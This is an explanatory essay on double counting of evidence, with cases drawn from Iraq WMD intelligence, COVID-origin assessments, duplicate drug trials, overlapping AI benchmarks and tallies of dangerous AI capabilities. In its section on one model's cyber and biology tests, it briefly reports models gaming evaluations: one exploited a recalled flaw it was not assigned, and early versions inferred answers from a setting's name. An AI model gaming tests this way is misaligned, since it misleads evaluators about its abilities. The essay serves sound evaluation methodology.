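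The October 2002 estimate attributed the mobile plants to "multiple" sources. Besides Curveball, there were three sources, each with one report. One was a defector associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 the Pentagon's service issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts began using the report again in July, and it reached both the estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) adds that this man had described mobile research laboratories, not production plants, so his report would not have confirmed Curveball's main claim even if he had been honest. Another of the three, an asylum seeker, took back his statements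 in October 2003.

Analysts also used Curveball's descriptions to locate sites in satellite images, then counted finding the sites as physical corroboration of his story, although they saw no mobile plants there. A CIA officer objected at a meeting in December 2002 that this corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the location. American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work, but a competent engineer could have invented a workable design. Some Iraqi notes that came to light in 1995 were independent of him, but they suggested only that Iraq had been considering mobile equipment in the mid-1990s.

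Other images contradicted him by showing a wall across the path he said the mobile units used. Analysts discounted these images, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. Images cannot test a source if analysts count matching ones in the source's favor and treat conflicting ones as enemy deception.

After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers that the CIA described as probable production plants. Curveball looked at photographs and said that some components resembled those he had reported. His account now supported the CIA's interpretation of the trailers, while that same interpretation seemed to confirm his account. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen.

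The apparent number of sources also made it easier to dismiss doubts. The only American intelligence official to have met Curveball before the war worried about his reliability. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a CIA analyst discounted these concerns on the grounds that the agency had multiple sources. A CIA division chief heard from a foreign official that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed there were other sources. In early 2004, travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq when he claimed to have worked on the program, and the CIA withdrew his reports that May.

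### Layering

The WMD Commission calls it "layering" when analysts build one judgment on another without carrying forward their doubts about the earlier one. Suppose an analyst makes three judgments in a row. The first is 80% likely to be right. Each of the others is 80% likely to be right if the one before it is right, and wrong otherwise. The last is then about 51% likely to be right (0.8³), but an analyst who treats the first two as settled will report 80%.

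The estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons had several such layers. Analysts thought Iraq had up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, largely because its accounts of old stocks had gaps and it had the capacity to make more. They then judged that Iraq had added much of this in the past year, because satellite images seemed to show chemical munitions moving through depots. The images turned out not to show chemical weapons. Some of the apparent increase in activity may also have come from more frequent imaging. The agencies had more than doubled their imaging of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and more pictures of a depot will show more trucks even if the traffic has not changed.

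Curveball had reported on biological weapons, but he influenced the chemical estimate too. A senior analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity. Curveball's reports pushed them back, because a country hiding one program was probably hiding the other. A reader of the estimate could easily have taken its two high-confidence findings as support for each other, without knowing that doubts about Curveball should have weakened both.

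Better counting might not have prevented the mistake. The Commission concluded that the failure came first of all from strong assumptions about Iraq's intentions, which made Curveball's reporting seem sufficient. An analyst who starts at 80% reaches 94% after a single report that favors the claim four to one, while an analyst who starts at 20% would have to count that report three times to get there. But an accurate count would have shown officials how much of the conclusion came from the analysts' assumptions, so officials could have questioned those.

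### Agencies as votes

People can also double count by adding up the organizations that hold a view. It is easy to do this with the US assessments of the origin of COVID-19, because news reports often present them as a tally. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, released in 2021, said the agencies were divided after examining "all available intelligence reporting". Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the virus most likely reached humans from an infected animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory incident was most likely.

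These were mostly different readings of the same material. ODNI reported that analysts who favored an animal origin gave weight to Chinese officials' lack of advance knowledge of the virus and to the many ways people could have caught it naturally. The agency that favored a laboratory origin gave weight to the inherent risks of coronavirus research, according to the Washington Examiner's *One US intel agency assesses with ‘moderate confidence’ COVID emerged from Wuhan*.

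The tally later changed for two different reasons. In 2023 the Energy Department moved to the laboratory side with low confidence in response to new intelligence, according to ProPublica. The CIA, still undecided that year, made the same move in January 2025, also with low confidence. CP24's *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab* (2025) states that no new intelligence prompted the CIA's change, and officials told CBS News that the assessment used "the same data".

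Two more agencies had therefore come to favor a laboratory origin since 2021, but only one of them had changed its view because of new evidence. A reader who treated the CIA's change as new evidence would have counted the same evidence twice. The change was still informative, because a fresh reading can catch mistakes in earlier ones. If several teams examine the same file and agree, a careless misreading becomes less likely, but they could still all be misled if the file itself is wrong or incomplete.

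A tally also treats unequal judgments as equal. Weighting the votes by confidence would not solve this, because no fixed number of low-confidence judgments equals one moderate-confidence judgment. A tally doesn't show whether agencies agree for the same reasons, either. The FBI and the Energy Department both favored a laboratory incident, but ProPublica reports that they did so for "different reasons". Their agreement is stronger than two endorsements of one argument if those reasons rest on separate, sound evidence, but it may be weaker if each agency found the other's argument unconvincing. To judge this, readers would need to know what evidence each agency relied on, which a tally leaves out.

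### Duplicate trials in medicine

Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, collected 84 reports of randomized trials of ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery. Nine trials accounted for 23 of the reports, so 14 reports were duplicates, and almost none of these clearly referred to the original. Counting each report as a separate trial would give 84 trials and 11,980 patients who received the drug, when there were actually 70 trials and 8,645 such patients.

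The researchers reported overestimates of 17% for trials and 28% for patients, which are the duplicates' shares of the published totals. Relative to the true totals, the literature overstated the number of trials by 20% and the number of patients by 39%.

The duplicates also made the drug look more effective. In the comparison with the most duplication, doctors had to treat 6.4 patients to spare one from vomiting, according to the 19 original reports. Adding six duplicates lowered the number to 4.9. Tramèr and colleagues call this a 23% overestimate because 4.9 is 23% less than 6.4, but the estimated number of patients helped rises by 31%, from 15.6 in every 100 to 20.4.

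If researchers had republished a random selection of trials, the average result would probably have stayed about the same but looked more precise. The average moved because the trials that appeared repeatedly were the more favorable ones. In those trials, 3.9 patients had to be treated for one to be helped, compared with 9.5 in the trials that appeared once. Double counting can therefore create false certainty on its own, and it also biases the estimate when people repeat striking results more often than dull ones.

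Duplicates can also make a drug look safer. If none of 11,980 patients suffers a particular side effect, the zero-success formula gives an upper limit on its rate of about 1 in 4,000, with 95% confidence. With 8,645 patients, the limit rises to about 1 in 2,900.

The duplicates were hard to spot. Four trials reappeared under entirely different authors' names, so someone who checked only the names would have accepted the copies as independent studies. Some duplicates also gave different numbers of patients. Tramèr and colleagues compared the data and wrote to the authors, but not all replied. The manufacturer supplied a list of trials that did not distinguish originals from duplicates.

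### A test of independence

A useful check for double counting is to ask whether the second result would still have appeared if the first had been wrong. If it would, it adds little or nothing. In terms of probability, once the first result is known, the weight of the second is:

P(second result, if the claim is true) / P(second result, if the claim is false)

Both probabilities take the first result as given. A copy of a report will appear whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. For an independent result in the opening example, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

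The same question also identifies evidence that is independent but has little bearing on the claim. A satellite image of a building is independent of Curveball's account, but the building would have been there even if he had lied about its purpose, so the image does little to support his claim about weapons.

Whether a second result counts as separate evidence depends on how the first might be wrong. Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack, but the testers may have left the answer in a file it could find. A second team that scores the same recording will also report a success, and so will a team that repeats the exercise with the file still in place. If a team builds a new exercise without such a file and the model succeeds again, that is new evidence that the model didn't need the answer. But if the worry is that the first exercise was much easier than attacking a real network,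 the new one helps only if it is more realistic. Evaluators therefore need to list the likely errors and check whether the second result could share each one. The same check applies to benchmarks that share questions.

Readers can apply the test only if they know where each result came from. The WMD Commission found that, even after the Iraq failure, US agencies had no electronic system for tracking the sources behind their finished assessments. When a source turned out to have lied, nobody could readily tell which assessments had relied on him.

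## How much do AI test suites overlap, and how should their results be combined?

AI test suites overlap a great deal, and a report can double count their results in two ways. It can count one ability several times because several tests measure it. It can also treat test items as independent when a single cause, such as a leaked answer key or a faulty grader, affects many of them. Researchers can detect the first problem by checking whether the tests rank many models in the same order. This check reveals almost nothing about errors with a shared cause, which testers have to look for within each model's results.

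### Why similar rankings don't reveal linked errors

Suppose two biology quizzes measure the same ability, and testers give both to a large number of models. The models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each quiz also adds a chance error with a standard deviation of 4 points, because it happens to contain some questions and not others. If the two errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores is:

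20² / (20² + 4²) = 400 / 416 ≈ 0.96

A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly together. The quizzes therefore rank the models almost identically. A developer that reports high scores on both as two dangerous abilities has counted one ability twice. The second quiz is still useful, because averaging the two scores cuts each model's error from 4 points to about 2.8 (4/√2) as the errors partly cancel.

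Now suppose the second quiz is a copy of the first, so both have the same error. The second quiz no longer adds any precision, but the correlation rises only from 0.96 to 1. The correlation is high in both cases because the differences in ability between models are much larger than the errors, so it is hard to tell from the correlation alone whether a second quiz is useful.

Testers can detect linked errors by looking for patterns in a model's results that its overall ability doesn't explain. If a middling model gets all ten questions on one topic right and all ten on another wrong, the results on each topic are probably not ten separate pieces of evidence.

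The correlation also depends on which models the testers compare. Among models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same two quizzes would correlate at 0.5 (16/32).

### How many abilities does a suite measure?

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how many separate abilities a set of tests measures. They start with a table that has one row per task and one column per model, and subtract each row's average so that differences in difficulty drop out. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits the remaining variation into separate patterns. The strength of the i-th pattern is its singular value, σᵢ. From these values they calculate the effective dimensionality, ED:

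ED = (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴

If one pattern accounts for all the differences between models, ED is 1. If K patterns account for equal shares, ED is K. Unequal shares give a value between 1 and K. For example, three patterns that account for 80%, 10% and 10% of the variation give an ED of 1/(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 1.5.

Sha and Zhao applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that scores models on six benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, the six scores had an ED of 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge), had a rank correlation of 0.96, so they ranked the models in nearly the same order. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the ED by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark.

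Counting the same ability more than once can change a ranking even when each score is accurate. Removing MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard dropped the top model to fourth place and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places.

The number of categories in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many abilities it measures. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, but the subject scores have an ED of only 1.1, so publishing all 14 gives readers little more information for comparing models than publishing one. Another benchmark, which tests whether models can use software functions, has 20 categories but an ED of about seven.

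ED tends to be too high when the table contains only passes and fails, and Sha and Zhao estimate that a correction would roughly halve it. The broadest benchmark they studied, BigCodeBench, had an ED of 29, but only about eight patterns were stronger than chance would produce, and two or three of those reappeared reliably when they split the models into groups. For the leaderboard, the estimate may be too low, because ED can't exceed the number of scores, which was six. When Sha and Zhao used a more detailed set of 43 scores for 188 of the models, ED rose to 4.5.

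The result also depends on which models are included. Across seven subsets of the leaderboard's models, the ED of the six scores ranged from 1.49 to 2.20. Scores on the mathematics and multistep reasoning benchmarks were negatively correlated among the 188 models (−0.64) but positively correlated across all 4,576 (about 0.5), largely because the full set had a different mix of model sizes. *BenchScope* is a preprint, and several entries in its reference list have placeholder numbers, so its exact figures deserve some caution. The overlap between BBH and MMLU-Pro is one of its firmer findings, because their correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97 in every subset.

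### Shared skills and general ability

Benchmarks in different fields also rank models similarly, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

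Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models, the smallest number that any pair of benchmarks Epoch AI included had in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.98. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering models released years apart will show higher correlations, because the newer models do better at almost everything. The same effect raised the correlation between the two quizzes when the models' abilities were far apart.

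Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single component accounts for about half the variation in a larger collection of scores. It considers two explanations that would produce much the same benchmark scores: models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated skills at once. Sha and Zhao make a similar point about individual tasks, which may correlate because they require the same ability or because they require two separate abilities that current models happen to have together.

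The second explanation matters for dangerous-capability evaluations because it allows a model to be strong in one skill and weak in another. A developer could train a model heavily on computer security and remove hazardous biology from its training data. The model's cyber score would be a poor guide to its biology score, even if the two had correlated at 0.9 across earlier models. Biology and cyber tests also concern different harms, with different thresholds and safeguards. A high correlation is therefore a reason not to count the two scores as separate signs of general ability, but it does not justify skipping either test.

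*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, August 2026) offers a way to separate general ability from a shared specific skill. It compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of physical AI, which test whether models can interpret space and objects as a robot would need to. Two pairs of benchmarks were close substitutes, with correlations of 0.876 and 0.860. Both benchmarks in one pair test pointing, which means marking the right place in an image. An average of all 12 scores therefore gives pointing 2/12 of the weight and reasoning about video only 1/12.

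When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each pair into one score, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. GPT-4o, which was relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places. They argue that a model's rank depends partly on how often the suite happens to test what the model is good at. They don't claim the new ranking is the correct one, because merging the pairs is also a choice.

They then estimated each model's general ability from nine unrelated benchmarks and removed its effect from the physical-AI scores. This lowered the average correlation between the physical-AI benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.25. The two substitute pairs still correlated at about 0.8, so the benchmarks in each pair appear to test the same specific skill. The correlation between a test of embodied reasoning and a test of spatial relations fell from 0.73 to 0.20, so most of their agreement came from general ability.

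The same calculation could show whether two virology tests measure a shared virology skill or whether their scores correlate only because stronger models do better on both. But it needs scores from dozens of models, and developers often run their dangerous-capability tests on only a few of their own. Navasardyan and Davtyan took most of their scores from published reports without systematically reproducing them, and they note that 51 models may be too few for some of their analyses.

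### When 200 items are worth 36

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought clustered standard errors, long used in the social sciences, to AI evaluations. They address the common case where test items come in groups. For example, a reading test may ask ten questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several wrong.

Miller's method starts with the ordinary standard error, SE₀, and adds a term for each pair of items in the same group:

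SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here n is the number of items, sᵢ and sⱼ are the model's scores on two different items in one group, and s̄ is its average score. The sum includes every such pair in both orders. If a model tends to do well on every item in one group and badly on every item in another, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

When every group has m items and the correlation between items in a group is ρ, the effective sample size has a simple form:

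effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a test has 200 items in 20 groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The effective sample size is 200/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36. If the model scores 60%, its standard error is 8.1 percentage points instead of the 3.5 that 200 independent items would give. The 95% interval widens from 53–67% to 44–76%. A developer with a warning level of 50% would think the model was clearly above it given the narrower interval, but not given the wider one.

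Adding more items to the same groups barely increases the effective sample size. With 20 items in each of the 20 groups, the test has 400 items and an effective sample size of 38. With only 20 groups, the effective sample size can never exceed 40, however many items the developer adds. Spreading the original 200 items over 40 groups of 5 would raise it to 67. Testers who want more information should therefore add new passages, programs or scenarios before they add questions about the old ones.

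The same problem affects claims that a capability is absent. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of six tasks, and all ten attempts at a task succeed or fail together. Sixty failures then amount to six independent ones, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 39%, instead of the 5% that sixty independent failures would give.

Clustered standard errors work only when testers know what the groups are and have enough of them. With only six or seven groups, the standard errors are unreliable. If one leak affects the entire test, the test is effectively a single group, and testers cannot detect the error from its scores alone.

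Even very weak correlations between items add up in a large test. An informal estimate from 2026 was based on results from about 70 models on roughly 1,000 items from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. After adjustment for each model's overall ability, the average correlation between two items was only 0.0008, but 1,000 items form about half a million pairs. If we treat the whole benchmark as one group, the formula gives 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.0008), so the 1,000 items carry as much information as roughly 560 independent ones. Adding more items of the same kind could never raise that equivalent number above about 1,260.

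This estimate came from a quick project, and its author lists serious caveats. The formula assumes that every item carries the same amount of information, which the author calls completely false. The estimate also uses an average across models in place of repeated runs of one model. Other methods gave correlations as high as 0.0019 on the same data, which would reduce the effective sample size to about 345. With a random subset of 200 items, the estimated correlation was 0.0015 ± 0.0010, so it was mostly noise.

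Many dangerous-capability tests have fewer than 200 items. Their developers usually can't measure a weak correlation of this kind from their own data, but they can calculate the standard error for several plausible values of the correlation and show whether the conclusion changes.

### Overlap in the tests of GPT-6 Astra

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical in cybersecurity, describes its tests in enough detail to show both kinds of overlap. OpenAI used six automated cyber suites, and outside evaluators ran others. At least four of OpenAI's six include flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers.

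*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, introduced one of these suites. *ExploitGym* (2026) and *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) describe two more. The table gives the versions OpenAI used.

| Suite | Contents | Overlap with other tests, or between items |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8 | Target shared with the next three suites |
| ExploitBench, newer internal version | 20 recent flaws in V8 | Target and basic design shared with ExploitBench |
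| SEC-bench Pro | 183 flaws in V8 and Firefox's equivalent, SpiderMonkey | Part of the target shared |
| ExploitGym | 869 flaws, of which 181 are in V8 | Part of the target shared |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs to analyze | All derived from 19 original programs |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges in undisclosed software | Built by OpenAI, like the newer ExploitBench |
| FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and Atomic Challenges | 226, 10 and 22 challenges | All from one outside evaluator, Irregular |
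| VCT, VCT-v2, HPCT and WCB | Biology tests | All run by one outside evaluator, SecureBio |

ExploitBench shows how one result can be counted many times. For each of 41 flaws, it checks 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. Astra scored 100%, equivalent to 656 steps. But a model that takes full control receives credit for all 16 steps, so these are at most 41 separate results. OpenAI also made five attempts at each flaw and counted the best outcome, so the 205 attempts aren't 205 separate tests either.

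The 41 results may be linked to each other. OpenAI believes the score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. A model that can recall one useful flaw could use it in several tasks, and ExploitBench would record each success separately.

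Lee and Brumley used the same 41 flaws to test another developer's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which took full control in 18 cases. Anthropic also describes the benchmark in its own account of exploit testing. A fault in the benchmark could therefore affect what readers believe about both companies' models.

OpenAI built the newer version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra could not have memorized published attacks on the new flaws, so this is good evidence that its success on the original test did not come only from memory.

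The newer version is much weaker evidence that Astra can attack many kinds of software. If the model is unusually good at V8, both versions will overstate how well it does elsewhere. Twenty flaws is also a small sample. Even if the model succeeded on all 20, the lower limit on its success rate would be only about 86%, assuming the results were independent.

The suites may share individual flaws as well as a target. *ExploitGym* takes its V8 flaws from the public issue tracker for Chromium, the project behind Chrome, and ExploitBench also uses publicly disclosed V8 flaws. OpenAI does not state in its card whether any flaw appears in more than one suite. The overlap may also change with new editions. The version of SEC-bench Pro that OpenAI used covered only the two JavaScript engines, but *SEC-bench Pro* now has 344 items and includes the Linux kernel, which ExploitGym also covers.

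A faulty grader can cause related errors across an entire suite. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader could not reliably detect whether a model had triggered the intended flaw, which limited how high models could score. OpenAI added an AI agent to review the results. ExploitGym also uses an AI judge to check that a model exploited the intended flaw. If the two AI judges make similar mistakes, the suites' results could agree because of those mistakes.

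SRE-Bench does not share the V8 problem, but its 262 compiled programs come in groups because they derive from 19 originals, or about 14 per original. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of them with four attempts at each. If the items were independent, the standard error would be 2.9 points. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 within groups, the effective sample size would be about 35 and the standard error 7.8 points. Astra's score of 99.2% would still be a clear improvement.

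The outside results add more breadth. FrontierCyber comes from Irregular rather than OpenAI, and Irregular did not plant the flaws or plan a route for the model. But Irregular's three suites come from one team, so they may share assumptions about difficulty or how to set up a model. OpenAI's supervised attack on a browser may also overlap with the V8 suites, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI has withheld the browser's name for security reasons.

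In biology, Astra achieved the highest scores SecureBio had seen on both VCT (57.8%) and VCT-v2 (57.7%). VCT-v2 appears from its name to be a revision of VCT, but the card doesn't report how many questions they share. Until OpenAI or SecureBio explains the overlap, readers should not treat the two records as separate findings. Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the other two tests, with 65.9% against 66.5% on HPCT and 61.6% against 67.6% on WCB. A summary that mentioned only the two records would exaggerate the improvement by leaving out these tests, and might also count one result twice.

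OpenAI retired another biology test partly because its tasks could share the same scoring errors. The test had 550 DNA design tasks, 50 for each of 11 proteins, and relied mainly on one family of prediction models to score the answers. OpenAI was concerned that a better score might mean only that an AI model had learned to reproduce the predictors' mistakes. Adding a thousand tasks scored the same way would not have solved this. In a second retired test, some early versions of Astra used the name of a setting to work out how many of five candidate answers were correct, which could have helped them on every item.

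### Combining the results

Developers should group tests that measure the same ability against similar targets. For Astra, the two ExploitBench versions, SEC-bench Pro and the V8 part of ExploitGym would form one group on browser engines. ExploitGym's tests of the Linux kernel and of other programs would go in other groups, so each part of ExploitGym would need its own score. Developers should also note which tests share a grader or data source, even across groups, because one fault could affect them all.

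Grouping involves judgment, so a developer could hide an alarming result by grouping it with three reassuring ones. Setting the groups before testing makes this harder, as does reporting the highest and lowest scores in each group along with the main result.

Each group should then appear once in the list of findings. The main result should come from the test closest to the real harm, with the others as supporting evidence. Anyone updating a probability should multiply the odds roughly once per group, as in the earlier example of three results from one observation. A group of tests with partly separate errors should get somewhat more weight than a single test, but much less than the same number of unrelated tests.

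A single average across groups is usually a poor measure of danger. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 10% of the time. The average is 63%. But if the attack requires all three stages and the outcomes are independent, the model completes it only about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). If any one stage is enough to cause serious harm, the 90% success rates matter most. Developers therefore need to explain how the abilities combine in a given threat before they combine the scores.

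Even within a suite, an average can hide differences between challenges. Astra's overall success rate on FrontierCyber was 38%, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model failed all seven of the hardest challenges, which is better evidence than the average of whether it can defeat the strongest defenses.

If a developer does publish a combined score, it should fix the weights before seeing the results. Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the top model changed 38% of the time. Even when the weights were close to equal, it changed 12% of the time. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. Fixing the weights in advance prevents a developer from choosing the most flattering ones, but doesn't make them correct. Weighting every test equally gives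 an ability more influence each time someone adds another test of it. Weighting every group of tests equally avoids this, but treats every group as equally dangerous.

Outsiders can check for linked errors only if they have results for individual items. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) liken publishing only a total score to reporting an exam average without the evidence needed to check the exam. They note that a rising average could mean that models have improved or that the test has leaked. Item results can help distinguish these explanations, for example by revealing questions on which success is only weakly related to performance on the rest of the test.

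Publishing dangerous-capability questions could help attackers and would let future models train on the answers. But the calculations in this section don't require the questions' text. For each question, a developer could publish an anonymous code, the question's group, and whether the model passed on each attempt. Outsiders could then calculate clustered standard errors. A trusted evaluator would still need to see the text to find questions that two suites share.

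Overlapping tests are worth keeping, even though they add little to a ranking. Sha and Zhao suggest that developers can drop one of two benchmarks that correlate above 0.9 without losing information. This makes sense for a leaderboard trying to save money, but it is risky for safety testing, where a second test of the same ability can reveal a fault in the first. If two tests normally give the same score and each has an independent error of 4 points, a gap of more than about 11 points (1.96 × √(4² + 4²)) should be rare. A model that scores 90% on an old test and 50% on a new one of equal difficulty has probably seen the old questions. If the scores agree, testers can be more confident in the result, unless the tests share a fault that raised both scores.

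## What goes wrong when dangerous capabilities are counted by model, region or evaluator?

A count such as "seven AI models can now help attackers" needs rules for what counts as one model, how strong the evidence of the ability must be, and how to handle a model that appears more than once. Without these rules, two careful people can reach different totals from the same reports, and a total can rise simply because more organizations have written about the same model.

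### What counts as one model?

Developers save a model many times during training. Anthropic calls these saved versions "snapshots" and also makes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Its outside evaluators may test a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. In a tally with a separate entry for each version, one model could easily appear four or five times.

In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) describes testing several snapshots and then making one determination, based on the release candidates and trends during training. A tally can sensibly group snapshots into one entry too, because they come from one training run and share most of what the model learned. The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute tested would then be one entry, with both results recorded under it.

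Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra filters for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is open only to vetted users. Whether to count them once or twice depends on the question the count is meant to answer.

| Question | Unit | Entries for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How many models have the ability? | Set of weights | 1 |
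| How many sets of safeguards need testing? | Configuration | 2 |
| How many dangerous abilities has the developer reported? | Model and ability together | 1 for each ability |

Most tallies of dangerous capabilities should count each set of model weights once, even if it is released under two names, because someone who stole the weights would get the same abilities under either name.

Testers can also measure a different model from the one named on the product. When the filters on Fable 5 detected a cybersecurity request in Anthropic's apps, they passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Someone who tested Fable 5 through an app could have recorded Opus 4.8's ability a second time under a new name. Developers using Anthropic's API got a refusal by default, so a tester there might have recorded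 no cyber ability. Neither test would have measured the cyber ability of the weights that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5.

### When the status changes

Suppose a researcher adds a row to a spreadsheet whenever a developer announces something about a dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and in September it decided that Astra had. The spreadsheet now has two rows, one suspected and one confirmed, and a summary might report "two models at or near the Critical level" even though both rows describe Astra. If the researcher kept one row for each model and capability, the September finding would replace the August status, and the old status and its date could go in a separate column.

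Health agencies have long had to classify cases by strength of evidence because they start counting patients before laboratory results arrive. Definitions vary by disease, but a suspected case usually has matching symptoms, a probable case has stronger evidence such as a link to a known patient, and a confirmed case has a positive laboratory test. Officials move patients between categories as evidence comes in. They also discard cases, for example when another illness explains the symptoms, so a cumulative total can fall.

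The totals for SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003, fell this way. The World Health Organization (WHO) defined a suspected case by high fever, a cough or difficulty breathing, and recent contact with a patient or travel to an affected area. A chest X-ray showing pneumonia could make the case probable. Under WHO's rules, a suspected case that met the definition of a probable case changed category, so nobody should have counted it in both.

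WHO's worldwide total of probable SARS cases was 8,437 on July 11, 2003, but 8,096 in its final table. Most of the drop came from Taiwan, which discarded 325 of its 671 cases. Singapore's total rose from 206 to 238. According to a note in WHO's table, laboratory information was insufficient or incomplete for 135 of the cases Taiwan discarded, so some of those patients may have had SARS.

A tally of AI capabilities should also be able to go down. If a developer finds that a model it had treated as dangerous is below the threshold, the entry should be removed from the suspected column. If the developer only stops testing, the entry should stay there with a note.

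WHO gave every country one definition, but each AI developer writes its own thresholds, which makes tallies across developers harder to interpret. OpenAI's "High" in biology and Anthropic's CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, don't cover exactly the same abilities. One company's wording can also change the count. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, saying it was hard to tell with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold. It later used the same wording for Opus 5.5, but not for Mythos 5.1. A tally of findings would therefore include only Mythos 5.1, while a tally that also accepts precautions would include all three models. Either could be useful if its title made clear what it counted.

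### One model in several countries' totals

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable AI models by country, using data from Epoch AI. It credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing the model works at an institution there. If a paper has authors in London and California, the model adds one to both the British and American totals. According to a footnote, "double-counting can occur".

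Epoch AI's database records the countries of the organizations that developed each model, and labels organizations tied to several countries "multinational". A company with offices in two countries could therefore get one label in the database but be counted twice in a count by authors.

Stanford HAI's report credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. These counts add up to 89, while the report's other charts cover 95 models for that year. The lower total doesn't rule out double counting, because the country chart covers only selected places.

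The report's chart of models by sector avoids double counting by giving joint work its own category. It shows 87 models from industry, one from academia, two others, and five from collaborations between industry and academia, for a total of 95. A country tally could have a similar category. It could also split each joint model between countries, giving Britain and the United States half each, though readers might find fractional counts hard to interpret. Crediting a model in full to every country involved is a reasonable way to show which countries can help build such models, provided that nobody adds the country totals together.

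Comparing totals from different editions of a report can also mislead. The 2026 edition of the AI Index counts 50 notable models from American institutions for 2025 and reports that releases fell in all major regions, so its American count for 2024 must be above 50. The 2025 edition counted only 40 for 2024, so comparing the two editions would show growth of 25% instead of a decline. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, and Stanford HAI warns that totals may not match those in the previous edition. A tally of dangerous capabilities would change in the same way whenever someone tested an old model for the first time, so a trend should come from a single edition.

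### Three lists with 21 entries and 13 models

Overlap between lists is easy to remove if the compilers name the models. Suppose institutes in three countries each list the models in which they have found a dangerous cyber ability. List A has 9 models, B has 7 and C has 5. A and B have 4 models in common, A and C have 3, and B and C have 2. Each of these overlaps includes the one model that is on all three lists.

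Adding the lists gives 21. Subtracting the overlaps removes the repeats, but it removes the model on all three lists completely, because that model was added three times and then subtracted three times. It has to go back in once:

9 + 7 + 5 − 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 13

Six models are on one list, six are on two, and one is on three, so the 21 entries cover only 13 models. A headline of "21 dangerous models" would exaggerate the number by about 60%.

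If the institutes don't name the models, outsiders can only put the number of different models between 9, if the longest list includes everything on the shorter ones, and 21, if no lists overlap. Raconteur reports that the AI Security Institute evaluated 22 anonymized models but published detailed results for only two. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 22 are also in another institute's total. Raconteur also reports 1.8 million attempts to misuse these models and more than 62,000 harmful behaviors, a success rate of about 3.4%. We can infer little from that rate about how many different weaknesses there were, because one weakness could have produced thousands of successes.

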